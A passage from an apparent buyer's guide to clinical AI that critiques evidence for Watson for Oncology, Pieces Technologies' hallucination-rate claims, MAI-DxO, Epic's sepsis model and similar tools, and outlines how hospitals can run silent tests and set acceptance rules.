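Reviewers can also overlook the threshold. Oehring and colleagues report agreement for colorectal cancer ranging from 48.9% to 91%. The lower figure comes from the Korean study of 656 patients, so it probably counts only "recommended" options. The upper figure comes from Aikemu and colleagues, who count both "recommended" and "for consideration" options. Part of the gap may come from the different definitions of agreement.

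When Watson and the hospital disagreed, often neither had made an error. Choi and colleagues listed the reasons for all 38 cases in which the hospital did not choose a treatment Watson labeled "recommended". In 19 of them, the Korean team chose S-1, a drug routinely used after stomach surgery in Korea but not in the United States. Three patients wanted to join a clinical trial, and three refused a drug that their insurance did not cover. Low agreement in Korea is therefore a good reason not to buy the product there, but it is a poor measure of medical quality because it mostly reflects Watson's American training.

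High agreement figures can mislead too, because two parties who nearly always make the usual choice will often agree by chance. In Kim and colleagues' study, the hospital team followed American national guidelines for 97.1% of patients. Kim and colleagues give two figures for Watson, 88.4% in the text and 92.8% in a table. If the second is correct, Watson and the team would both follow the guidelines or both depart from them about 90% of the time by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Kim and colleagues' value was 0.255, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

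Clinicians may also have known Watson's answer when they chose a treatment. Seven of the nine studies in the meta-analysis used no blinding or did not describe any. Zhou and colleagues thought this would not affect the results, which seems too generous. Choi and colleagues write in one place that their team had already decided on treatment when Watson analysed the cases, and in another that the team referred to Watson's choice when making its final decision. If the second account is right, some of the agreement came from Watson's influence.

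### The masked comparison at Bumrungrad

In a better design, independent judges rate the system's recommendation and the doctors' treatment decision without knowing which is which. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues did this at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok for *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (2021). They identified 276 patients treated there for breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer between January 2017 and July 2018. The treating doctors had not seen Watson's advice.

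Nurses entered the cases into Watson, and staff paired the treatment each patient had received with Watson's "recommended" option. Staff recorded matching pairs as identical, with no further review. They put the other pairs in random order and hid the source of each treatment. A panel of experienced oncologists from the same hospital then rated each treatment as acceptable or unacceptable by consensus. Removing eight cases, mostly small-cell lung cancers, left 313 pairs. There were more pairs than patients because Watson sometimes recommended more than one treatment.

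| Result | Breast | Colon | Lung | Rectal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, so not judged | 44 | 54 | 48 | 20 | 166 |
| Different, both acceptable | 31 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 53 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 18 | 8 | 19 | 2 | 47 |
| Only the clinicians' unacceptable | 15 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 18 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 28 |
| Total | 126 | 70 | 88 | 29 | 313 |

The panel rejected Watson's option in 75 pairs (47 + 28, or 24%) and the clinicians' treatment in 47 pairs (19 + 28, or 15%).

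The paper's abstract includes neither number. Its headline result is that 70% of Watson's options were identical or acceptable alternatives to the hospital's treatment. The results section wrongly describes this as the share of Watson's options that the panel found acceptable. The 70% is the 219 pairs in the table's first two rows, in which both treatments were acceptable. Watson's option was also acceptable in the 19 pairs where only the clinicians' treatment failed, which brings its total to 238 pairs, or 76%. The clinicians' treatment was acceptable in 266 pairs, or 85%. The 70% figure therefore understates Watson's score and leaves out the doctors' higher one. It would also have fallen if the doctors had made more mistakes, even if Watson's options had been just as good.

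The gap between 24% and 15% is probably not due to chance. In 66 pairs the panel rejected one treatment and accepted the other, and the rejected one was Watson's 47 times. If both treatments were equally likely to be the rejected one, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries. That estimate treats every pair as independent, although some patients supplied more than one. The gap also varied by cancer. For breast cancer the panel rejected 36 of Watson's options and 33 of the clinicians', while for lung cancer it rejected 24 of Watson's and 9 of the clinicians'.

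In the 32 pairs where the panel accepted both treatments but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the doctors' 14 times. The panel gave reasons for some of its choices in its notes. It rejected Watson's chemotherapy for a 75-year-old with lung cancer as too toxic at that age. For a 70-year-old whose lung cancer had spread, it rejected the doctors' choice of radiation alone because it thought the patient should have chemotherapy.

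Several features of the design favoured the hospital's doctors. "Acceptable" meant compliant with Bumrungrad's own practice, and the judges worked there. A treatment that was normal in New York could fail just because it was unusual in Bangkok. The panel also considered cost, and Watson had no information about local costs.

Other features of the study favoured Watson. It included only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand, so the panel never saw advice that a Thai doctor could not have followed. When Watson recommended several options, the pair counted as identical if any of them matched the doctor's treatment. If none matched, the study excluded the pair to protect the masking, so these cases could add to the agreements but never to the rejections. The panel also met in 2019 and judged treatments from 2017 and 2018, some of which had gone out of date. Staff ran the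 cases through Watson after treatment, and the paper's methods don't include a version number, so Watson may have had newer information than the doctors.

Another weakness is that the counts above treat all 166 identical pairs as acceptable. The panel would probably have rejected some of them, since it rejected both treatments in 28 of the 147 pairs it did judge. Those rejections would raise both rejection rates by the same amount and leave the difference unchanged.

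IBM Watson Health paid for the study, and IBM staff were among the authors. That interest shows in the conclusion, which calls Watson's options "generally consistent" with those of oncologists outside the United States. The same interest makes the counts more believable, though, because they go against the product. Bumrungrad's doctors chose treatments acceptable to their senior colleagues more often than Watson did. Nobody measured whether Watson's choices would have left the patients worse off.

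### Whether doctors decided better and patients lived longer

McNamara and colleagues tried to measure Watson's effect on doctors. Ten oncologists who did not specialise in breast cancer chose treatments for breast cancer cases, first alone and then with Watson's options, shown alongside historical data from the company Cota. The share of their choices that Watson rated "recommended" or "for consideration" rose from 75.5% to 95.3%, and they concluded that the system had improved treatment decisions.

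But the study scored doctors by how often they agreed with Watson, so a doctor who copied its recommendations without reading the cases would have scored 100%. Breast cancer specialists, who saw some of the same cases, scored 89.7% alone and 88.5% with Watson. The non-specialists therefore ended up agreeing with Watson more than the specialists did, which looks more like deference than expertise. For an 85-year-old woman with cancer in five lymph nodes, Watson recommended hormone treatment, while all three specialists chose chemotherapy. The study would have counted a non-specialist's switch from chemotherapy to hormone treatment in her case as an improvement.

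Some of the change was probably real, since in nearly nine cases out of ten the specialists also chose an option Watson accepted. Scoring the non-specialists against the specialists' choices would have shown how much. The paper was co-written by staff of IBM and Cota, including Andrew Norden, whose leaked slides had criticised the design of IBM's agreement studies.

Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a Chinese study in which doctors changed 5% of their decisions after seeing Watson's advice and adherence to guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. The two figures cannot come from the same set of decisions, because changing 5% of them can raise adherence by at most five percentage points, not eight. A buyer would have to ask for the denominator of each. Adherence to guidelines is a better reference standard than Watson's own colour ratings, because someone other than the seller wrote the guidelines.

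Mao and colleagues found that patients whose treatment matched Watson's options lived longer than the others, and took this as some evidence that Watson can help patients towards a good prognosis. The difference may instead reflect how ill or poor the patients were. Agreement fell from 87.5% in stage I cancer to 47.1% in stage IV, and Mao and colleagues point out that people with advanced disease may have given up treatment or chosen cheaper drugs. Disagreement was still associated with shorter survival in their regression, but a regression cannot adjust for poverty or frailty that nobody recorded. Aikemu and colleagues saw the same pattern in Shanghai and thought that older age and more complex disease had probably played a crucial role. Doctors in both hospitals had chosen treatments without Watson, so the survival difference cannot be an effect of using it. Testing a claim about outcomes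 would require comparing patients whose doctors had the software with similar patients whose doctors did not, preferably with random assignment. None of the nine studies in the meta-analysis was randomised.

### A claim sheet for Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI software that summarizes hospital patients' records. PR Newswire's *Pieces AI solution integrated within Children's Health pediatric inpatient clinical operations* describes the product as a 100-word account of a patient's course. The software is not strictly an AI advisor, because it summarizes rather than recommends, but clinicians act on its summaries. The company's advertising left out much of the information a claim sheet requires.

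In an August press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients. It gave the "hallucination rate", or how often the software produces false or misleading content, as "<.001", and the rate of severe hallucinations as less than 0.1%. Those are the same number, since 0.001 is 0.1%. Dallas Innovates' *Irving’s Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI’ for Health Systems* reported later that year that the company put the severe rate at "under 0.001%", a hundred times lower. The software may have improved that much in a few months, or someone may have added a percent sign to ".001". A buyer could not tell which without a definition of the rate, the method used to measure it and the software's version number.

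The company went on to advertise the later figure. According to *Texas AG uses consumer protection law*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, it claimed a "critical" or "severe hallucination rate" of "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000". It also advertised that the software drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software.

On 18 September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced an agreement with the company. The office had found the error rates "likely inaccurate" and thought they might have deceived hospitals. Its press release does not include any error rate that the office measured itself.

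The agreement has three main terms. If Pieces advertises a measurement of its software's output, it must explain what the measurement means and how the company calculated it. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company may instead have a third-party auditor substantiate the figure. Pieces must not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated statements about the product, including how the company tests it. It must also give customers documentation of the software's known or foreseeable harmful uses, the kinds of data and models behind it, its intended use and its limitations.

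These duties last five years, though the company told HIPAA Journal that the state could rescind the agreement after one year. In *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, Rangel (2024) expected the state to monitor compliance periodically. Texas imposed no monetary penalty, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024).

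Pieces denied breaking the law and stood by its figures. In a statement reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it said the press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement gives the state's backing to two entries of the claim sheet, the measure and how the company arrived at it, but does not establish whether the error rate was right. Pieces could comply fully without naming a comparator, a version or a result that would count as failure. The product has kept selling. By the time MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Ohio, chose it, it had produced more than 6.7 million summaries.

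A hospital filling in the sheet would first have to decide whether to count errors per summary or per patient. A million summaries for 72,000 patients is about 14 each, so a severe error in 0.1% of summaries could affect as many as 1.4% of patients. The hospital would also have to ask whether the error rate is for the software alone. In its release, the company attributes part of the low rate to "human-in-the-loop supervision", so the rate may describe text that a person had already checked.

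"Severe" needs a definition too, and people other than the seller should apply it. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis, 2026) sets out to supply one by adapting an engineering method in which reviewers list the ways a process can fail and score how serious each would be. The definition should cover omissions. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026), a synopsis of a trial of AI-drafted discharge summaries, names missing details as the main remaining concern, and a company that counts only hallucinations may not count a missing allergy. Reviewers in that trial judged none of 100 summaries likely to cause severe harm, which is reassuring but would not be unusual even if 2% of summaries were dangerous.

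The advertised rate is much easier to refute than to confirm. A hospital would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. But if the claim were true, there would be only a 3% chance of finding any severe errors in 3,000 summaries, so finding even one would put the claim in serious doubt. If reviewers found none, that would support the company's earlier figure of less than 0.1% but would not confirm the later one.

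The completed sheet below uses 3,000 summaries for that reason. The right-hand column is an example for one hospital that other hospitals can copy and adjust.

| Entry | What the company advertised | Completed claim sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Severe hallucination rate of "<1 per 100,000" | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contains a severe error when it reaches our staff |
| Task | Summarises, charts and drafts clinical notes | Writes a 100-word summary of an inpatient's stay from the electronic record |
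| Users | Doctors and nurses, "so they don't have to" | Ward doctors and nurses, who read the summary at handover and can still open the full record |
| Patients | Inpatients across many specialties | All adult inpatients over three months, with no exclusions for long or complicated stays and one randomly chosen summary per patient |
| Comparator | In the 2023 release, studies finding serious errors in up to 10% of medical records | Summaries that our own staff wrote for similar patients, which the same reviewers check in the same way |
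| Reference standard | None in the advertised claim | Two clinicians with no tie to the company compare each summary with the full record separately, and a third settles disagreements |
| Measure | "Hallucination rate", with no unit in the advertised claim | Summaries with at least one severe error, divided by summaries checked, with false statements and omissions also counted separately |
| Threshold | "Critical" or "severe", with no definition in the advertised claim | An error is severe if a clinician who believed the summary could have caused death, serious injury or a harmful delay in treatment |
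| Software version | None in the advertised claim | The version installed on the first day, before anyone edits its text; if the company changes the model or its instructions, the count starts again |
| Result that counts as failure | None | One severe error in 3,000 summaries: we reject the advertised rate and ask the company to justify it. Seven, or a higher rate than in our staff's summaries: we also reject the 0.1% figure of 2023 or the claim to be safer than staff, and stop using the summaries until the company has explained the errors |

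## Why systems do worse in use than in demonstrations

Software may do worse in a hospital than it did in a test, even if the company reported the test honestly and the buyer wrote down every condition of it. Sometimes the test was easier than the job. In other cases the software is as good as the test suggested, and the trouble comes from the people using it or from a later update.

### Cases that someone has already tidied

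On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which has a language model play a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and make a diagnosis. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that it diagnosed 83% of complex cases correctly, against 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. The South Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives scores of 80% for the software and 47% for physicians on more ordinary cases. Those cases came from a major database of emergency room admissions, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, a Reuters story.

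*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the simulation works. It uses 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each case opens with a summary of two or three sentences. The software or doctor being tested then asks questions and orders tests, and a second language model, the "gatekeeper", answers from the full case file. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

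This exam is harder than a multiple-choice test, and a high score on it is evidence that the software can decide what to ask, which tests are worth ordering and when to stop, provided the answers it gets are true. Memorization probably does not explain the result, because the researchers held back the 56 most recent cases, most newer than the models' training data, and the software did about as well on those. Physicians who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight and concluded that none had given the diagnosis away.

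No patient took part in the 2025 simulation. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," but the simulated cases start with one. The summary of a 52-year-old man in Argentina includes "fever and hypoxemic respiratory failure" and a blood measurement, so a clinician had already examined him and decided what mattered. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language and never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question, as a patient might.

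Every patient in the journal's cases also had a disease that somebody eventually identified. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives because the cases included no healthy patients or harmless complaints. A tendency to diagnose rare diseases in people who don't have them would not lower the software's score in this test, but it would do a lot of harm in a family doctor's practice. The emergency cases are closer to everyday work, but if they include only admitted patients, they leave out everyone the hospital sent home. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will test the tool on triage in emergency waiting rooms.

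Demonstrations of software that reads images often leave out bad pictures. Google's software for spotting diabetic eye disease had performed about as well as specialists on stored photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports what happened when nurses used it in Thailand. The software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade, partly because the rooms were often not dark enough. A sensitivity figure calculated only on gradable photographs leaves out the patients whose photographs were rejected.

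### A handicapped comparator

In 2025, Nori and colleagues compared MAI-DxO with 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, who averaged 19.9% accuracy. The best of them reached 41%. The researchers barred the doctors from using search engines or any other online source because the journal's cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. This was a sensible precaution, but it also took away resources that doctors would normally use when puzzled. In the abstract, the researchers describe the software as four times as accurate as the doctors.

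The *Science* study has a fairer comparison. Physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and the internet, as 박 reports, so the references reduced the software's lead from 61 points to 47. The doctors were still at a disadvantage because they were generalists working alone, whereas in a hospital a generalist would refer such a patient to a specialist or a team. Nori and colleagues ask whether the software should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. The 36% is a reasonable baseline for a remote clinic with one doctor, but a teaching hospital would need to know how its own specialists do on the same cases.

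Another 2026 *Science* paper, by Brodeur and colleagues, used the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, a difference of nine patients. The model and the doctors both worked from text. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) points out that text leaves out the images, sounds and nonverbal cues that clinicians rely on. This put the doctors at a greater disadvantage than the model. Even so, this smaller lead is more informative for a hospital than the 47 points, because the records came from ordinary emergency patients and not from a journal's collection of puzzles.

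### Different patients

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained software on X-rays from two American institutions. Its AUC fell from 0.931 on new X-rays from those institutions to 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

The study also found why the software did worse at the third site. About 34% of the X-rays from one training hospital showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the other. The software could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, and ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at their lungs, would have scored 0.861. Part of the pooled score of 0.931 therefore came from recognizing the hospital, which was useless at the third site. A buyer who saw only the pooled score could not have guessed this, but separate results for each hospital would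 probably have exposed it.

Patients also differ within a hospital. In the studies of cancer software that Oehring and colleagues pooled, agreement with doctors was 66.6% for fitter patients and 58% for frailer ones. The frailer group had only 120 people, so the difference could be chance, but a clinician would expect lower agreement for frailer patients because guidelines rest mostly on trials in fit patients.

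### A target that leaks the answer

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic Systems, whose electronic records most American hospitals use, sells a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, after hundreds of hospitals had already switched it on. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* describes the data Epic used to develop the model.

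| | Epic's own figures | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | More than 400,000 encounters, three health systems, 2013–2015 | 38,455 hospitalisations, one health system, 2018–2019 |
| Definition of sepsis | Billing codes | Clinical criteria, which also fixed the time of onset |
| AUC | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |

Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the Michigan hospitalisations. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and caught 843 of the sepsis cases. It missed the other 1,709, giving it a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model still had some use, because it identified 183 patients with sepsis to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

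These numbers became misleading as they spread. Hospital Pharmacy Europe said that the manufacturer had reported finding 76% to 83% of sepsis cases and that the real figure was 63%. Those percentages are AUCs, not the share of cases found, which was about half the 63% the article gave. The same article says clinicians would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case. That assumes they re-examine a patient every time the score is above the threshold and look only for sepsis that begins within the next four hours. If each hospitalisation is counted once, the figure is about eight.

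Some of the drop from Epic's figures may be due to different patients, but the definition of sepsis also matters. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the senior researcher, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that a definition based on billing codes alone was "imprecise". Billing staff assign codes after the patient has left, largely from what the doctors diagnosed and treated. The model also used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the order would raise the patient's score, and the prediction would count as correct once the stay was billed as sepsis, even though the doctor had already suspected it.

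Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model's AUC was about 0.87. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it fell to 0.62. When they also excluded scores recorded after a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a sign that the doctor already suspected infection, the model did no better than chance. The third result matters most to a hospital, because an alarm is most useful when nobody has yet thought of sepsis.

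Nori and colleagues found a similar leak in their simulation. At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when a case file had no result for a test. Both doctors and models could infer from this that they were on the wrong track, so the gatekeeper now makes up a result in these cases.

The model also did poorly elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer et al., 2024) reported a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. STAT had reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model, changing its definition of sepsis onset and making it rely less on antibiotic orders, and had advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. Those changes answer the main criticisms, but they also mean that 0.63 describes a product Epic has replaced, and that each hospital that follows the advice uses a model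 nobody has tested anywhere else.

### Users who ask badly or ignore good advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 people in Britain. Each person read a description of a medical problem, named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had settled the right answers in advance. The researchers assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home.

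When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. These people did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the transcripts, many people left out important symptoms in their first message. The models often mentioned a relevant condition, but people did not always pick it out from the others listed. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was advised to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

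Bean and colleagues then repeated the study with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results did not predict how real people would do. This is a good reason not to use MAI-DxO's conversations with a gatekeeper to predict how it would do with patients. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions, but checking this would require another test with real people.

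Medical training does not remove the problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone about 90%. The doctors who had GPT-4 mostly kept to their own opinions, which may be reasonable when a doctor cannot tell whether the software is right in a particular case.

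Doctors may also stop using a system as they tire. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes a prospective trial in an emergency department where exhausted doctors stopped clicking on an accurate tool as their shifts went on. A demonstration would be unlikely to reveal this because it is shorter than a shift.

### Software that changes after the test

A product built on a language model can perform very differently when its maker swaps the model. On the 304 journal cases, with the same simple instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 49.3% and its o3 scored 78.6%. A seller could truthfully describe products built on either one as "powered by OpenAI". Nori and colleagues consider it an advantage that MAI-DxO works with models from many companies, since a hospital would not have to keep up with each new release. A hospital using MAI-DxO would still have to find out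 which model it was running.

A system's results also depend on its settings. The 2025 version of MAI-DxO scored 85.5% when several panels worked in parallel, at an estimated $7,184 in tests per patient. With a budget, it scored 79.9% at $2,396, compared with $2,963 for the physicians' tests. A hospital could not get both the highest accuracy and the saving over physicians with the same settings.

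A model can also change while its name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared GPT-4's answers to the same questions in March and June 2023. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. Although the task was not medical and models have improved a great deal since, the result matters to buyers because a hospital using either model over the internet would have had a different product in June without installing anything.

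### Language models and cancer treatment

Language models are now being applied to cancer care, where Watson for Oncology struggled, and much of the published evidence again comes from cases written by researchers. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making in oncology* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that connects GPT-4 to tools for reading scans and pathology slides, a database of gene mutations and a library of cancer guidelines. The researchers tested it on 20 realistic but invented patients. The system covered 95 of the 109 points that experts had said good answers should contain, while GPT-4 without the tools covered 33. The experts judged 223 of the system's 245 statements correct, but about one in four of its citations did not support the statement it was attached to.

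The gain from the tools is large enough to be convincing. The invented patients are a bigger limitation. As with Watson's training, the person who writes the case decides which facts are relevant, while in a real record those facts are scattered among hundreds of pages.

How well a system appears to perform also depends on whom it is compared with. Palepu, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Specialist-level Oncology Care*, tested Google's medical model on 50 invented breast cancer cases. The model did better than trainees and oncology fellows but worse than attending oncologists. A company could truthfully advertise only the comparison with trainees and fellows.

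Live studies of cancer software are rarer. Of the 31 studies that Oehring and colleagues reviewed, three followed patients prospectively. All three tested older systems that apply written guidelines, not language models. OncoDoc, developed with a Paris hospital, matched the doctors' decisions in 93.4% of cases. MATE, which British teams used in their breast cancer meetings, matched them in 93.2% of 1,056 cases, and a Dutch system did so in 85.3%. These agreement rates have the same weaknesses as Watson's, but agreement was still high in real meetings, probably in part because the systems' makers built them on the guidelines of the country where the doctors worked. A company selling a language model for the same meetings could run the same kind of study.

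### Where performance held up or care improved

The clearest success is in breast screening. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomised about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with software that decided which scans needed two readers and marked suspicious areas (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*). Screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44% less reading work.

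The extra cancers detected could have been harmless, so Gommers and colleagues (2026) counted the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which are the ones that screening missed or that grew quickly. There were 82 in the software group and 93 in the other. The difference could be chance, but the trial was designed to rule out a substantial rise, and it did. Most of the causes above did not apply, because the women were ordinary screening patients, the radiologists used the software in their daily work, and the comparison was with normal practice.

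A language model has also helped in live clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The software read the record as the clinician typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, so clinicians did not have to think of questions to ask it. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the software. At first those clinicians left red warnings unresolved about as often as colleagues who could not see them, and the rate fell only after Penda coached its staff and adjusted the alerts. Patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the software used, took part in the study, and the result would be stronger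 if another group repeated it.

Even Epic's first sepsis model did some good. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (Tarabichi et al., 2022) reports a trial that randomised 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Ohio. When doctors and pharmacists could see the model's warnings, patients with suspected sepsis got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and they spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The trial was small and limited to one hospital, but it is still a better test of the product than any AUC. A mediocre alarm may be useful where a pharmacist is ready to act on it, but may only add noise on a ward where nobody has that job.

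### Signs a buyer can look for

| Cause | Where it showed | Sign in the seller's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selected or tidied cases | MAI-DxO's journal cases; eye photographs in Thailand | Every test patient has a disease, the cases come from journals or were written for the test, or the seller cannot say how many cases it excluded |
| Handicapped comparator | Generalists barred from searching in Nori and colleagues | The doctors had no reference books, colleagues or access to the patient, or they were not the specialists who would normally decide |
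| Different patients | Pneumonia software at a third hospital | The seller gives one pooled figure and no separate results by hospital, or the disease was much more common in the test than it is locally |
| Target that leaks the answer | Epic's sepsis model | The inputs include doctors' own orders, or the seller cannot say how often the alert came before a doctor had acted |
| Users who ask badly or ignore advice | Bean and colleagues; Goh and colleagues | The accuracy figure is for the software alone, and the seller has no trial with the intended users and no record of how often they open or follow its advice |
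| Software that changes after the test | GPT-4 between March and June 2023 | The study names a different model or version from the contract, or the advertised accuracy and cost come from different settings |

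## Measuring performance on site, before and after launch

A seller's evidence can rule a product out, but only a test on the hospital's own patients shows how well it works there. The hospital should first run the software silently and judge the results by an acceptance rule written beforehand. If the software passes, the hospital should launch it to a few users, check it routinely, and give a named person the authority to switch it off. Many hospitals skip some of these steps. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of American hospitals in which, in 2024, 58.1% monitored their AI after launch, and most of those did not check continuously for drift.

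### The silent test

In a silent test, the software runs on live cases and stores its answers, while clinicians treat the patients without seeing those answers. *STEP* (2026), which describes a system for running such tests in pathology, specifies that the software must be frozen. If the version changed partway through, neither version would be fully tested. Afterwards, the hospital compares the stored answers with the reference standard.

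Running the software on last year's records takes days, while a live test takes months, and the archive already holds the eventual diagnosis for many of the patients. A hospital should probably test on old records first, since a product that fails there doesn't need a live test. But old records can make the software seem to give warnings earlier than it could have. For example, a blood result that reached the ward at noon may be stored with readings from eight in the morning, and software that uses both can seem to have given a warning at eight. A live test shows whether the data arrive in time and whether the answer comes early enough to be useful.

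A hospital could also go straight to a randomised trial, in which some clinicians use the software and others do not. A trial measures the effect on care, which a silent test cannot do because nobody acts on the output. But the trial would expose patients to errors that a silent test would have caught, so it makes more sense as a later step.

Chatbots are harder to test silently because somebody has to ask the questions. Singapore General Hospital tested a chatbot that advises staff on preparing patients for surgery. According to *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual before typing in their questions and recording whether the chatbot agreed. This let the hospital test the chatbot on questions as its own staff phrased them. The weakness is that the staff had just made up their own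 minds when they judged the chatbot's answers. Judges who do not know which answer came from the software, like the panel at Bumrungrad, would be fairer.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent tests in articles published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported AUCs or similar technical measures, but far fewer reported checking the software's output against what was clinically true at the site. Without that check, a silent test examines little more than the data connections. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, called the lack of formal guidelines for these tests "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

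The hospital should also decide beforehand what to do if the software flags a danger that the doctors have missed. If someone reads the stored flags every day and phones the ward, the patient may benefit, but the test is no longer silent. One reasonable compromise is for a clinician outside the treating team to review only the most serious flags and record every call to the ward.

### The acceptance rule

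The last entry on the claim sheet gives the result that would count as failure. An acceptance rule expresses that entry as a number of patients and a number of errors, and the hospital has to set both numbers before it sees any results.

Suppose a seller advertises a sensitivity of 90%, and the hospital wants to find out if it is really 80%. Bad luck could make a true 90% product look worse than it is, and the hospital accepts a 5% risk of rejecting one for that reason. Good luck could make an 80% product look better, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of catching one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of patients it needs is roughly:

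n = [z_α × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the advertised sensitivity and p₁ is the lower one that the hospital wants to detect. The values z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that match a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting and a 20% risk of wrongly accepting. With these numbers:

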